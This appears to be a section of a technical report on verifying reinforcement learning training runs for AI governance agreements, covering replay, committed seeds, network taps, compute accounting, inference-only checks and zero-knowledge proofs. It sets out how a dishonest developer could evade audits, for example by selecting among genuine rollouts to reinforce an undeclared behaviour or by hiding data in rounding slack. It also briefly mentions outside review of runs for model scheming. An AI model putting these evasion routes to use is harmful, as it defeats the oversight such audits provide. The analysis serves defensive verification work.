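Reinforcement learning could instead achieve uniqueness by having the prover commit in advance to the starting weights, prompts, seeds, environment, grader and software, provided that all of them behave deterministically. Version 0 of the policy then determines the first batch of rollouts, that batch determines version 1, and so on to the end. The prover therefore could not adjust the rollouts to explain a particular set of final weights. Every choice that the prover can still make during the run,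 such as picking a seed or dropping a rollout, weakens this guarantee. A choice among n options weakens it by at most log₂ n bits, the same limit that Rinberg and colleagues apply to a choice among n tokens. Even Choi and colleagues' scheme lets the prover choose a 32-bit number so that it can repeat an experiment with different seeds, which allows about four billion different runs on one dataset.

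### The argument the verifier wants to make

The verifier would like to reason as follows:

1. The declared program, run on the logged inputs, gives the reported weights.
2. The logged rollouts fit the committed policy versions.
3. The observations and rewards came from the declared programs and services.
4. The log leaves out nothing relevant.
5. Therefore, the run happened as declared.

Replay, scoring and regrading provide evidence for every premise except the one about omissions, which this section calls completeness. (Cryptographers use that word for a different property, that every honest prover passes, and Liu and Sharma use it in their sense.)

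### Updates that replay without training anything

A replayed update proves little if the prover's program does something other than train. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that overwrites the weights with values computed elsewhere and stored in the data. The replay would still match to the last bit because the verifier would run the same program.

Baker and colleagues propose restricting the program's form. The prover divides its code into three parts: the forward pass and loss function, the gradient calculation, and the update rule. The verifier isolates each part in a sandbox and passes the data between them itself. The update rule can use only the current and past gradients, and Baker and colleagues suggest limiting it to 10,000 characters, which is too short to hold a stored set of weights. The verifier can also substitute its own gradient calculation and then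 concentrate on reading the forward pass and the loss function. The loss function takes more reading in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because it contains the masks, the advantages and the correction ratios.

A verifier who replays only a sample of the updates can miss changes made in the others. Choi and colleagues simulated a prover who added undeclared computer code, equal to 5 percent of the data, to one segment of a GPT-2 run. Their memorisation test missed the code because it can test only for data that the verifier knows about. But the weight change in that segment was unusually large, and replaying the segment exposed the addition. A verifier can therefore measure the weight change in every segment and replay those where it is unusual. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would still escape detection.

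Replay also doesn't show how the starting weights were trained. A prover could complete a forbidden run and then declare the resulting model as the starting model for a permitted one. Liu and Sharma's protocol assumes that the verifier holds the full starting state, which prevents the prover from substituting another one later but doesn't show where the weights came from. To check their origin, the verifier needs a separate audit of the starting model's training, and perhaps of the training of the model before that.

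### Rollouts that fit and responses that are real

Checking a rollout against a committed seed restricts what the policy could have produced much more tightly than checking the rollout's likelihood, except for near-ties within the scoring tolerance. But someone who chooses the seed can try several and keep the rollout they prefer.

The evidence from tool outputs and rewards also depends on the assumption that nothing is missing from the record. A signed tool response may be one of several that the prover requested, and a correctly graded rollout may be one of many that the grader scored.

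### Genuine rollouts in a misleading log

An honest developer's log of training batches normally omits many rollouts. According to *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), a proposal for auditing whether companies train on users' documents, reinforcement learning pipelines often filter, deduplicate or subsample their data before training. Jaghouar and colleagues filtered the data for INTELLECT-2 twice. Before training, they used a smaller model to remove problems that were too easy or too hard. During training, they left out every group whose rewards were all equal and kept generating rollouts until they had a full batch with non-zero advantages.

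Such a filter can discard most of what the model writes. Esther Xin found that 67 percent of groups had equal rewards under the strictest answer checker she measured. At that rate, the run in the running example would have to generate about 388 groups and drop 260 of them to fill one update of 128. A log of the training batches would omit two-thirds of the rollouts even though the prover had done nothing wrong.

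Suppose that the prover also selects for something undeclared. The run rewards correct answers to mathematics problems, and a certain phrase appears in one answer in 64. For each place in the batch, the prover generates 64 answers and keeps one that contains the phrase, if any does. The phrase then appears in about 63.5 percent of the logged rollouts instead of 1.6 percent. If the prover favours the phrase only in correct answers, the trainer will reinforce it, so the selection acts as a second grader even though the declared grader doesn't check for the phrase. Yet the policy generated every logged rollout, the declared grader assigned every logged reward, and the updates replay exactly.

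Choosing one of 64 genuine rollouts can convey up to 6 bits, since 2⁶ = 64. No check on individual rollouts can detect this choice, because any of the 64 would have passed. Over the 1,024,000 rollouts of the running example, the choices could convey 6.1 million bits, or 768 kilobytes. This requires a lot of computation, because each extra bit per rollout doubles the number of candidates the prover has to generate.

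Checking more rollouts doesn't help detect selection, because selection makes no individual record false. The verifier could check all million rollouts and find nothing. Random audits limit how many records could be false, and Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sets out the statistics. If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that at most 0.1 percent of all records are false, however large the run. In the running example, 0.1 percent is 1,024 rollouts, the size of one update.

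The verifier can learn more by comparing the whole log with new samples. It loads version 400, generates rollouts for the same prompts, applies the declared filter and looks for differences. It can train a classifier to tell logged rollouts from new ones, so it doesn't have to guess the phrase. If the prover was honest, the classifier should do no better than chance. This test would expose the crude selection described above, but a slight preference spread over many updates would be much harder to distinguish from chance. How far a prover could steer a large model with such preferences is an open experimental question.

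A prover can also repeat a stretch of training and choose which attempt to log. Jaghouar and colleagues report that their preliminary runs collapsed, and a developer whose run collapses may well go back to an earlier checkpoint and try again. If the prover trains updates 400 to 420 eight times and logs only one attempt, its choice carries up to 3 bits of information, but the eight resulting models may behave quite differently. The prover should therefore commit to checkpoints as it creates them and declare the branches it abandons.

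Omissions would also mislead people who read the log for other reasons. *we need 3rd party training run assessments* proposes that outsiders examine a run's checkpoints, rollouts, environments and reward signals for evidence of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. If the developer had removed the most worrying rollouts, the outsiders would reach the wrong conclusion even though the remaining records were authentic.

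### Logging what the filter removed

The simplest remedy is to keep the discarded rollouts and their rewards. The verifier can then apply the declared filter to every rollout and confirm that exactly the training batch remains. With 388 groups per update, the log of tokens and log-probabilities in the running example would grow from 134 to about 400 gigabytes, still much less than one 1.4-terabyte checkpoint.

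Replay can verify the filtering only if the prover commits to the filter before it sees the rollouts. Otherwise, it can choose the rollouts first and then write a rule that selects them. The rule also has to be repeatable. "Drop groups with equal rewards and take the next prompt on the list" is repeatable, but Yang and colleagues keep the first 512 rollouts to finish, and which ones those are depends on the speed of their machines.

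The prover also has to commit to the prompts and their order. In INTELLECT-2, each contributor's software selected problems using a seed computed from the contributor's address, the training step and the number of files already submitted. Validators repeated the calculation, which stopped contributors from picking easy problems. The seed did not determine the random draws within an answer, so a contributor willing to use extra computing power could still have generated several answers and submitted only one.

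A prover asked for its discarded rollouts could withhold some of them, so the verifier needs to know how many to expect. The prover can number every planned rollout in advance by update, prompt and attempt, then log either the rollout or a reason for its absence under each number, so that the verifier can see if any are missing.

### Seeds the prover cannot choose

Numbering the attempts does not stop a prover from generating 64 candidates for attempt 5 and logging only the best. Preventing this requires a seed for attempt 5 that the prover does not control.

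*Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) describes a run in which a central coordinator trained a 9-billion-parameter model on rollouts from 161 outside accounts. For each policy version, the coordinator drew a secret number and published its hash. It derived the random numbers for every token from that secret, the prompt, the policy version, the rollout's index and the token's position. Anyone who generated the fifth rollout for a given prompt and version received the same random numbers, so requesting them again gave no new draw. The trainer then computed which token its own copy of the model would have picked, and trained on that token wherever the two differed, which happened for 1.21 percent of tokens.

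The run made 158 updates on 15.75 billion tokens, almost as many tokens as the running example. Using the imposed random numbers slowed generation by 0.7 percent on one type of GPU with 16-bit weights. These results are good evidence that seeds supplied from outside are practical at that scale, including for coding and terminal tasks.

Fanucci and El Hassani also note that a dishonest contributor could still generate a whole group of 16 rollouts, look at them, and withhold the group. Their mathematical bound on bias does not cover this kind of selection. A contributor also receives the random numbers for the whole rollout at once, so it could in principle choose early tokens with later draws in mind. Each departure from the prescribed draw would, however, count as a mismatch. Revealing each number only after the contributor had committed to the preceding text would prevent this, but would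 conflict with asynchronous generation.

In their system, contributors who withhold a group lose their payment for it. A developer under audit would lose only some computing time, so the rules have to limit gaps in another way. Suppose the developer may drop any 14 of 142 groups in each update without explanation. Its choice of which groups to drop can convey about 63 bits per update. This is far less than the 6,144 bits it could convey by choosing one of 64 candidates for every rollout, but it adds up to about 63,000 bits over 1,000 updates. Requiring the developer to fill every place would remove this choice.

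Fixed seeds also help the verifier investigate missing rollouts. If the developer blames a crashed machine, the verifier can generate the rollouts itself from the committed weights, prompts and seeds, then check whether they have something in common. This doesn't work for rollouts that depended on a live service.

The coordinator in Fanucci and El Hassani's run was trusted and controlled the trainer. In an audit, the developer controls the trainer. If it also supplied the secret number, it could draw many and keep the one it liked, so the number has to come from someone else, and a public source would do. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) discusses a randomness beacon run by NIST, the US standards institute, which publishes 512 random bits every minute. Users can combine the beacon with other sources so that the result is random as long as at least one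 source is.

Two parties can also produce a number together. Each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and a fixed formula combines them, so neither side controls the result. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use this procedure in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* to randomise network traffic.

With either method, the prover must commit to version 400 and its prompts before it learns the number that determines the seeds. Otherwise, it could alter the prompts until the seeds suited it.

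Baker and colleagues point out that if output depends on a value from the verifier, it must have been generated after the verifier sent that value. If the prover also has to commit to the finished rollouts by a deadline, the verifier knows how much time the prover had at most. Generating the rollouts for one update in the running example takes roughly 7 to 23 processor-hours, or 5 to 17 minutes on 80 processors. Generating 64 candidates for each place would take those processors at least 5.6 hours, so a half-hour deadline would rule that out unless the prover had other hardware. This check is most useful for agents with live tools, whose rollouts can differ even with the same seed.

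The choice of what to audit needs similar protection. *VeriLLM* chooses which positions to check by hashing all the participants' commitments together after everyone has posted them. But if one prover wrote all the commitments, it could compute the hash privately and revise them until the sample was favourable. Including a beacon value published after the commitments in the hash prevents this.

### Network records

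All these rules apply to records the prover supplies, but the prover may have done work that it never recorded. The verifier needs evidence from outside the log to find such work.

Cankaya and colleagues propose recording everything that enters or leaves an AI data centre. A device on each connection hashes the contents of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Optical splitters, which duplicate the light in a fibre, let the prover see what the verifier receives, so the two sides don't need a processor that both trust. The prover keeps the original data, and the verifier can later demand the data behind any hash.

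Cankaya's system overview adds a manifest in which the prover states what each stretch of traffic was, such as a file download or the answer to a request. For a reinforcement learning run, the manifest would connect the traffic to the log. A prover who invented a log afterwards would have no recorded traffic to match it. If an agent searched the web in 64 candidate rollouts and the log contained only one of those rollouts, the search traffic from the other 63 would be unexplained.

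A device at the edge of the data centre would miss rollouts that never left the building. Cankaya suggests that for inference the monitored unit could be as small as a few hundred processors. Applied to the inference engines in a reinforcement learning run, this would record new weights entering the unit and finished rollouts leaving it, with the time of each. The prover could still generate many candidate rollouts inside the unit and send out only the ones it chose. Monitoring the trainer is harder because its processors exchange far more data. The unit would have to include the whole training cluster, or the devices would have to sample traffic on the much faster internal connections.

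Traffic volume is also a poor guide to hidden reinforcement learning. Much of reinforcement learning is inference, so it needs little communication between servers, as *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out.

The design is mainly meant to stop a prover from getting the results of undeclared work out of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, if replay tolerates rounding differences, a prover could still hide about 0.1 bits in each output token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would largely close this channel, but the results of biased selection could still leave because they are part of the declared model's weights.

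Cankaya warns that a hardware fault or a bug in the audit software can cause a mismatch that looks the same as cheating. He argues that the parties need to agree beforehand on a procedure that discloses progressively more until they can establish the cause. Normal failure rates can help them judge whether hardware is to blame. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's experience that one unexpected hardware failure occurs per 50,000 GPU-hours. The running example would use fewer GPU-hours than that in total, so hundreds of rollouts lost to separate hardware failures would be hard to believe.

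### Accounting for chip time

Selection takes computing power, which the verifier can try to account for. It counts the processors and their active hours, for instance with electricity meters, and compares the total with the time the declared work should have taken. Baker and colleagues give a simple formula:

hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a processor's peak speed that the work achieves. Estimates range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent.

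For the running example, the weight updates take about 7,000 processor-hours at 400 trillion operations per second. Generating the rollouts takes another 7,000 if decoding is 3 times as slow as scoring, and 23,000 if it is 10 times as slow. The total is between 14,000 and 30,000 hours. If the verifier accepts 30,000 hours and the prover needs only 14,000, the remaining 16,000 are enough for a second run of the same size. Training agents makes the estimate even less certain, because processors may sit idle while tools run.

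Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume the work was efficient, so that a prover cannot hide anything by being faster than expected. An honest but inefficient developer could then not account for all its hours, so they suggest giving it technical help. Cankaya proposes using exact replay to confirm the batch sizes and how the work was divided among processors. These largely determine how fast decoding should have been, so the batch record that makes rollouts reproducible would also make the estimate of that speed more precise.

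A verifier with even a rough account of the processor time used could detect heavy selection. Generating 64 candidates for every rollout in the running example would take at least 448,000 processor-hours, 32 times the low estimate for the whole declared run. Doing so for only ten updates would take about 4,400 extra hours, which would fall within the verifier's uncertainty.

A prover can also try to account for hidden work by overstating the work it declares. Baker and colleagues mention claiming to have repeated jobs that ran only once and padding programs with unused calculations. If nobody examined discarded rollouts, a prover could also claim to have generated thousands that it never did. The verifier should therefore include discarded rollouts in its sample. Fanucci and El Hassani's system audits 15 percent of the groups that it does not train on.

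Employees can also provide evidence. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, some of whom may know things that contradict the declaration. An engineer who wrote an undeclared filter could report it even if it left no trace in the log.

### Which claims need which premises

Few rules require a verifier to establish everything about a run. The table shows what it needs for four common claims.

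| Claim | Updates replay | Rollouts fit the policy | Observations and rewards match | What the log must not omit | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run used no more than the declared compute | needed | needed | not needed | discarded rollouts, abandoned branches, and computing for graders and simulators | processor counts and hours |
| The run used only permitted data | needed | needed | needed | prompts, tool outputs and extra updates | inspection of the data and tests of the final model |
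| The run used only the permitted reward | needed | needed | needed | rollouts that the prover could have selected from | examination of the grader and loss function |
| The run began from the declared model | needed, from the first update onwards | not needed | not needed | any training before the first logged update | the starting model's own training record |

Proving the claim about the starting model requires the least from the log, because even a batch of badly chosen rollouts leads from one set of weights to the next. The compute claim requires genuine rollouts, because the prover could use invented ones to account for processor time it spent on something else.

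To check the data claim, a verifier can supplement the log with tests of the finished model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares a released model with an earlier checkpoint to judge whether particular prompts contributed to its training. Prompts that the earlier model already handled well leave only weak traces. In *Behavioral Canaries*, an auditor uploads specially written documents to a company's service, gives feedback on the answers, and later looks for signs that the company trained on the documents. Neither test depends on the developer's log, so both could reveal data that the developer left out.

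The reward claim is the hardest to establish, because selecting rollouts can have the same effect as changing their rewards. A verifier can read the whole grader and recompute every score and still not know what behavior the training encouraged. To find out, the verifier also needs seeds from a source outside the prover's control, prompts and filters that the prover committed to beforehand, and an entry for every rollout that should exist.

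## Verifying rollouts as inference instead of replaying training

To check a whole reinforcement learning run, a verifier needs committed seeds, preserved sandboxes, archived graders and a log with no gaps. Some people who work on verification would leave this for later and start with the simpler claim that a data centre's monitored chips only run inference from permitted models and do not train new ones. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) calls this inference-only verification.

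Generating rollouts is inference, so these checks would cover much of a reinforcement learning run. Generation takes between half and three-quarters of the processor time in the running example, and it took about four-fifths of the computation in INTELLECT-2. But a check that treats rollouts as ordinary inference can't show whether anyone is training on them.

### Where inference ends

Suppose a coding assistant repairs a customer's date-handling program, and the same model makes the same repair in a training sandbox. Both repairs use the same weights, engine and kernels, and could even produce the same tokens. The sandbox repair is a rollout only because a grader scores it and a trainer uses it. The customer conversation can also become training data weeks later if the company decides to train on it.

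*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their computing power. It classes rollouts as "internal inference", along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. Inference that helps train more capable models counts as capabilities work. Each log entry for inference also records whether the output feeds into training. In one example disclosure, 19 percent of the computing power serves customers, and another 2 percent serves customers but also produces text that the company later trains on, directly or after paraphrasing.

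This classification depends on what happens to the text afterwards, so an auditor has to trace the text through the company's records. The distinction also matters for policy. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of growing inference compute depend crucially on whether it improves deployed models or forms part of a training programme inside the lab.

The weights offer a clearer boundary. A run has to change the policy to achieve anything, and the running example goes through 1,000 updates. If the verifier accepts output only from a fixed list of weights, rollouts from version 0 pass and rollouts from version 1 should fail. A tolerant scoring check can't easily distinguish neighbouring versions, so the policy might drift for some time before the verifier detected it. Exact regeneration would leave much less room for undetected drift.

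### The case for starting with inference

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents its Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan puts inference-only verification first and verified training second.

One reason for this order is that a pause on training would otherwise be very expensive. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, points out that the technical tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Working tools would allow the data centres to reopen, which David expects would make a treaty less costly and more likely.

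Inference-only verification can also exploit the fact that processors training a model together have to exchange gradients or weights, while processors serving users mostly receive prompts and send answers. The plan therefore includes limiting the data rate between racks of processors, periodically wiping their memory, and recording network traffic so the verifier can recompute a sample of it.

A hypothetical limit of 10 megabytes per second for each rack would slow the delivery of new weights but hardly affect the rollouts. Loading a full new policy version of 200 gigabytes would take 5.6 hours, while the token IDs of all 1,024 rollouts in an update total 67 megabytes and could leave the rack in seven seconds.

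These measures don't have to stop training completely. The AI Futures Project estimates that the unmonitored share of the world's computing power might be as low as 0.1 percent, at the optimistic end of its range. If so, a thousandfold slowdown on the monitored chips would be about enough, because beyond that point the unmonitored chips would do most of any secret training.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wiping memory every few minutes, which would erase a new checkpoint before the developer could finish uploading it to the inference servers. It also proposes recomputing outputs to keep hidden communication below 0.01 percent of capacity, so that a developer could not send out covert rollouts. Its author thinks that any one of the proposed measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and guesses that a way around them would take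 at least a year to develop unless AI-driven research moves quickly. Governments could use that year to improve verification.

Engineers have started working on verification equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR, the scoring method from Karvonen and colleagues, on a rack of Nvidia H200 processors. Lucid Computing, a startup, tests verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones.

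The targets are still some way off. In an initial test of provable memory wiping, Amodo's engineers needed about 24 hours for one rack and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Keeping solid-state drives out of the racks might reduce the time to about 43 minutes, still longer than the target of a few minutes. Rinberg and colleagues' detector held hidden communication to under 0.5 percent. If the target percentage measures the same thing, it is 50 times stricter.

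### The case against relying on it

Lui warns against placing all or most technical and political bets on inference-only verification, though she does not consider it useless or argue for rushing into training verification. Inference-only checks could support a coordinated global pause. Training verification would check that training stays within agreed restrictions, such as a maximum number of operations. She considers this arguably more demanding, but it would allow some training to continue.

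Her warning matters most if governments agree to something short of a pause. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a slowdown, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing power, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. The company still trains models. A verifier with inference-only tools could confirm that most of the chips only ran permitted models, and treat the remaining chips as the most that could have been used for training.

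Reinforcement learning weakens that limit. If the chips outside the training area can generate rollouts for the chips inside it, the training area has to compute only the weight updates. In the running example, it could then support two to four times as much reinforcement learning as if it also generated the rollouts. The verifier would have to either count those rollouts as training or stop the inference chips from loading each new policy version.

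The estimate that a pause gains at least a year also depends on how fast AI can do research, and an inference-only rule lets companies keep running research agents. Verifying a separate claim that Amodo lists would help, namely that the model a company serves, for example for its internal AI research, is a specific one that has passed certain evaluations. This would limit which models do the research but not what they discover.

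### Proofs of compartmentalization

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for verifiers who want to rule out training without reading the code a data centre runs, since developers want to keep that code secret and unfamiliar code may be hard to interpret. The test checks whether a workload is compartmentalized, meaning that it divides into units that each stay within limits on the size of the input, the size of the output, and the amount of computation that turns the input into the output.

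The prover commits to the model and software, and network taps record hashes of the traffic. The prover then divides the traffic into pairs of inputs and outputs. The verifier picks some pairs, and the prover has to reproduce each output from the paired input and the committed starting files, within a computation limit. The prover can do this on its own machines while the verifier compares hashes, so the prompts and weights stay private.

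In the running example, a rollout takes about 66 kilobytes of token IDs and 3.3 × 10¹⁵ operations. If the limits are 1 megabyte for the input, 1 megabyte for the output, and 3.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, every rollout fits, using about a tenth of the allowed operations. A whole weight update doesn't fit, because it takes 10¹⁹ operations, about 300 times the limit.

Splitting the update into smaller pieces doesn't help the prover, because the pieces have to pass too much data to one another. Computing the gradient for one rollout takes only about 10¹⁶ operations, which is within the limit. But the gradient has a value for each of the 100 billion weights, so at two bytes each it fills 200 gigabytes, or 200,000 times the output limit. The next update also needs the new weights and optimizer state, which take up 1.4 terabytes and aren't among the committed files.

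Reuter and colleagues argue that frontier training necessarily lacks the property, and that a data centre could not pass their protocols during a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to pass them.

Most of a reinforcement learning run can be verified as inference, because rollouts are independent and small. A data centre that generated a million rollouts from one committed model would pass, regardless of how the text was used later. The prover has difficulty once it changes the weights. A rollout from the new weights can't be reproduced from the committed model and a short prompt, so the new weights would have to count as part of the rollout's input.

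The verifier can catch even a single change to the weights by sampling any later rollout, because all of them depend on the change. Small updates are a greater concern. Storing only the changed weights reduces a new version in the running example from 200 gigabytes to about 4, or from 200,000 times the input limit to about 4,000. Training a small adapter instead of the whole model would narrow the margin further. The limits may also have to rise, because agents that read screenshots or video need much larger inputs than a text prompt.

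A practical agreement would also have to let companies install new models occasionally. Each approved model could be the next policy version in a slow reinforcement learning run, with the rollouts generated in the monitored data centre and the weight updates computed elsewhere. The verifier would therefore need to ask how each new model was trained before approving it, which is the question inference-only verification was supposed to postpone.

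### Proving training steps without revealing them

Peigné and colleagues propose using zero-knowledge proofs to verify training itself while keeping the model's architecture secret. These proofs convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The design covers pretraining of dense models and has four stages.

1. Before training, the prover publishes a hash that covers the architecture and training procedure, the dataset and the initial weights. Hash trees let it later prove that one batch or one layer belongs to the commitment without revealing the rest.
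2. During training, the processors hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The auditor's network taps separately hash the traffic between servers, so the prover can't invent a consistent record of computations that never happened.
3. The auditor picks a step. The prover reruns it from stored weights on its own processors and feeds the intermediate values into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that executes code and proves that it did so correctly.
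4. The virtual machine checks that these values match the earlier hashes. It then recomputes randomly chosen pieces, such as one row of a layer's input multiplied by one column of its weights.

The virtual machine never repeats the whole step, which avoids most of the computation. It also uses the processors' native 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Earlier systems converted models to integer arithmetic, so they proved a slightly different calculation from the one that trained the model.

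The design produces three kinds of proof. One covers the start of the run, a second covers sampled steps, and a third shows that a rule, such as a limit on total computation, has held throughout.

| Source of overhead | Estimated share of training cost |
|---|---|
| Making the computation deterministic | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% |
| Storing recent weights | under 0.1% |
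| Total | about 2–10% |

These are estimates for a 405-billion-parameter model. The determinism figure comes from testing a 7-billion-parameter model on eight processors, and the hashing figure assumes a faster kernel than the one Peigné and colleagues measured, which had an overhead of up to 3.3 percent. The total also leaves out the overhead of generating the proofs. The total would be higher for runs that split individual layers across processors, because deterministic settings for that kind of communication currently reduce bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné and colleagues propose a custom kernel to fix this, and expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, which would be mid-2029.

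The design by Peigné and colleagues does not cover reinforcement learning. They list it as OP-11 of thirteen open problems, an entry that includes training from human feedback, AI feedback and rule-based rewards. They describe it as an extension that would not require a redesign, although they acknowledge that frontier models increasingly depend on it.

The extension would need to be large. Instead of committing to a dataset, the prover would have to commit to prompts and seeds at the start and to each batch of rollouts as it arrived. The training specification, which describes a single training step, would also need to cover sampling, tools and graders. The network check works only if the step's inputs fully determine the traffic, but in asynchronous training the traffic also depends on when rollouts finish. Deterministic generation would add to the 2 to 10 percent overhead.

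Recent work on proofs of inference could supply one missing part. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which proves that a committed model produced a particular response. Its developers suggest that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 for a 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, at 72 to 94 times the cost of ordinary inference. The fastest earlier system that Peigné and colleagues list took 15 minutes for a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

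At that overhead, a verifier could demand proofs for a sample of rollouts but not for all of them. In the running example, a sample of 3,000 is enough to show with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of all rollouts are false. Proving that sample would take 21 to 28 percent as much processor time as generating the entire run, assuming the overhead stays the same for rollouts 16 times as long as the 1,024-token requests for which Pogorelec gives proof sizes.

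Each policy update also requires a new commitment to the model's weights. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to prepare a commitment, which then covers roughly 16 million requests, but a policy version in the running example generates only 1,024 rollouts before the next one replaces it. Preparing commitments for all 1,000 versions would take about 650 hours at the same speed. The proofs would also leave the tools, the rewards and the choice of rollouts unverified.

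### Which claim each method can support

The methods are easier to compare by the claim a verifier wants to establish.

| Claim | Methods | What reinforcement learning adds |
|---|---|---|
| No training happened on these chips | scoring against permitted weights; proofs of compartmentalization | rollouts pass, and someone may train on them elsewhere |
| Training stayed within a limit | processor accounting; audited logs; zero-knowledge proofs of a running total | the parties must decide which rollouts count |
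| This particular training happened | replay; zero-knowledge proofs of sampled steps | rollouts, tools, rewards and selection all need evidence |

For the first claim, the verifier needs a nearly complete record of what enters and leaves the chips, but it doesn't need the reward function, the training code, or the reason a model wrote something. Replay can't support this claim, because a prover can submit one honest run for replay while carrying out another that it doesn't disclose.

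For the second, the verifier needs an agreed way of counting. The weight updates in the running example take about 1.0 × 10²² operations. Including the rollouts that the trainer used raises the total to 1.3 × 10²². If the run also discarded two-thirds of its rollouts, counting those too would raise the total to about 2.0 × 10²², twice the count for the updates alone. The choice of what to count matters even more when the limit is in processor-hours, because generation uses processors less efficiently. Dean and Larsen think that additional auditing measures could keep the error in a company's reported allocation to about 6 percent under significant adversarial pressure, but the auditor must first settle which category each rollout belongs to.

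The third claim requires the most evidence, but some agreements need that claim verified. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the reinforcement learning in the running example would add roughly a thousandth of that. If this training taught a model to break into computers, it would still barely count toward a limit on computation. A verifier would have to examine the prompts, the grader and the rollouts to find out what the model was taught.
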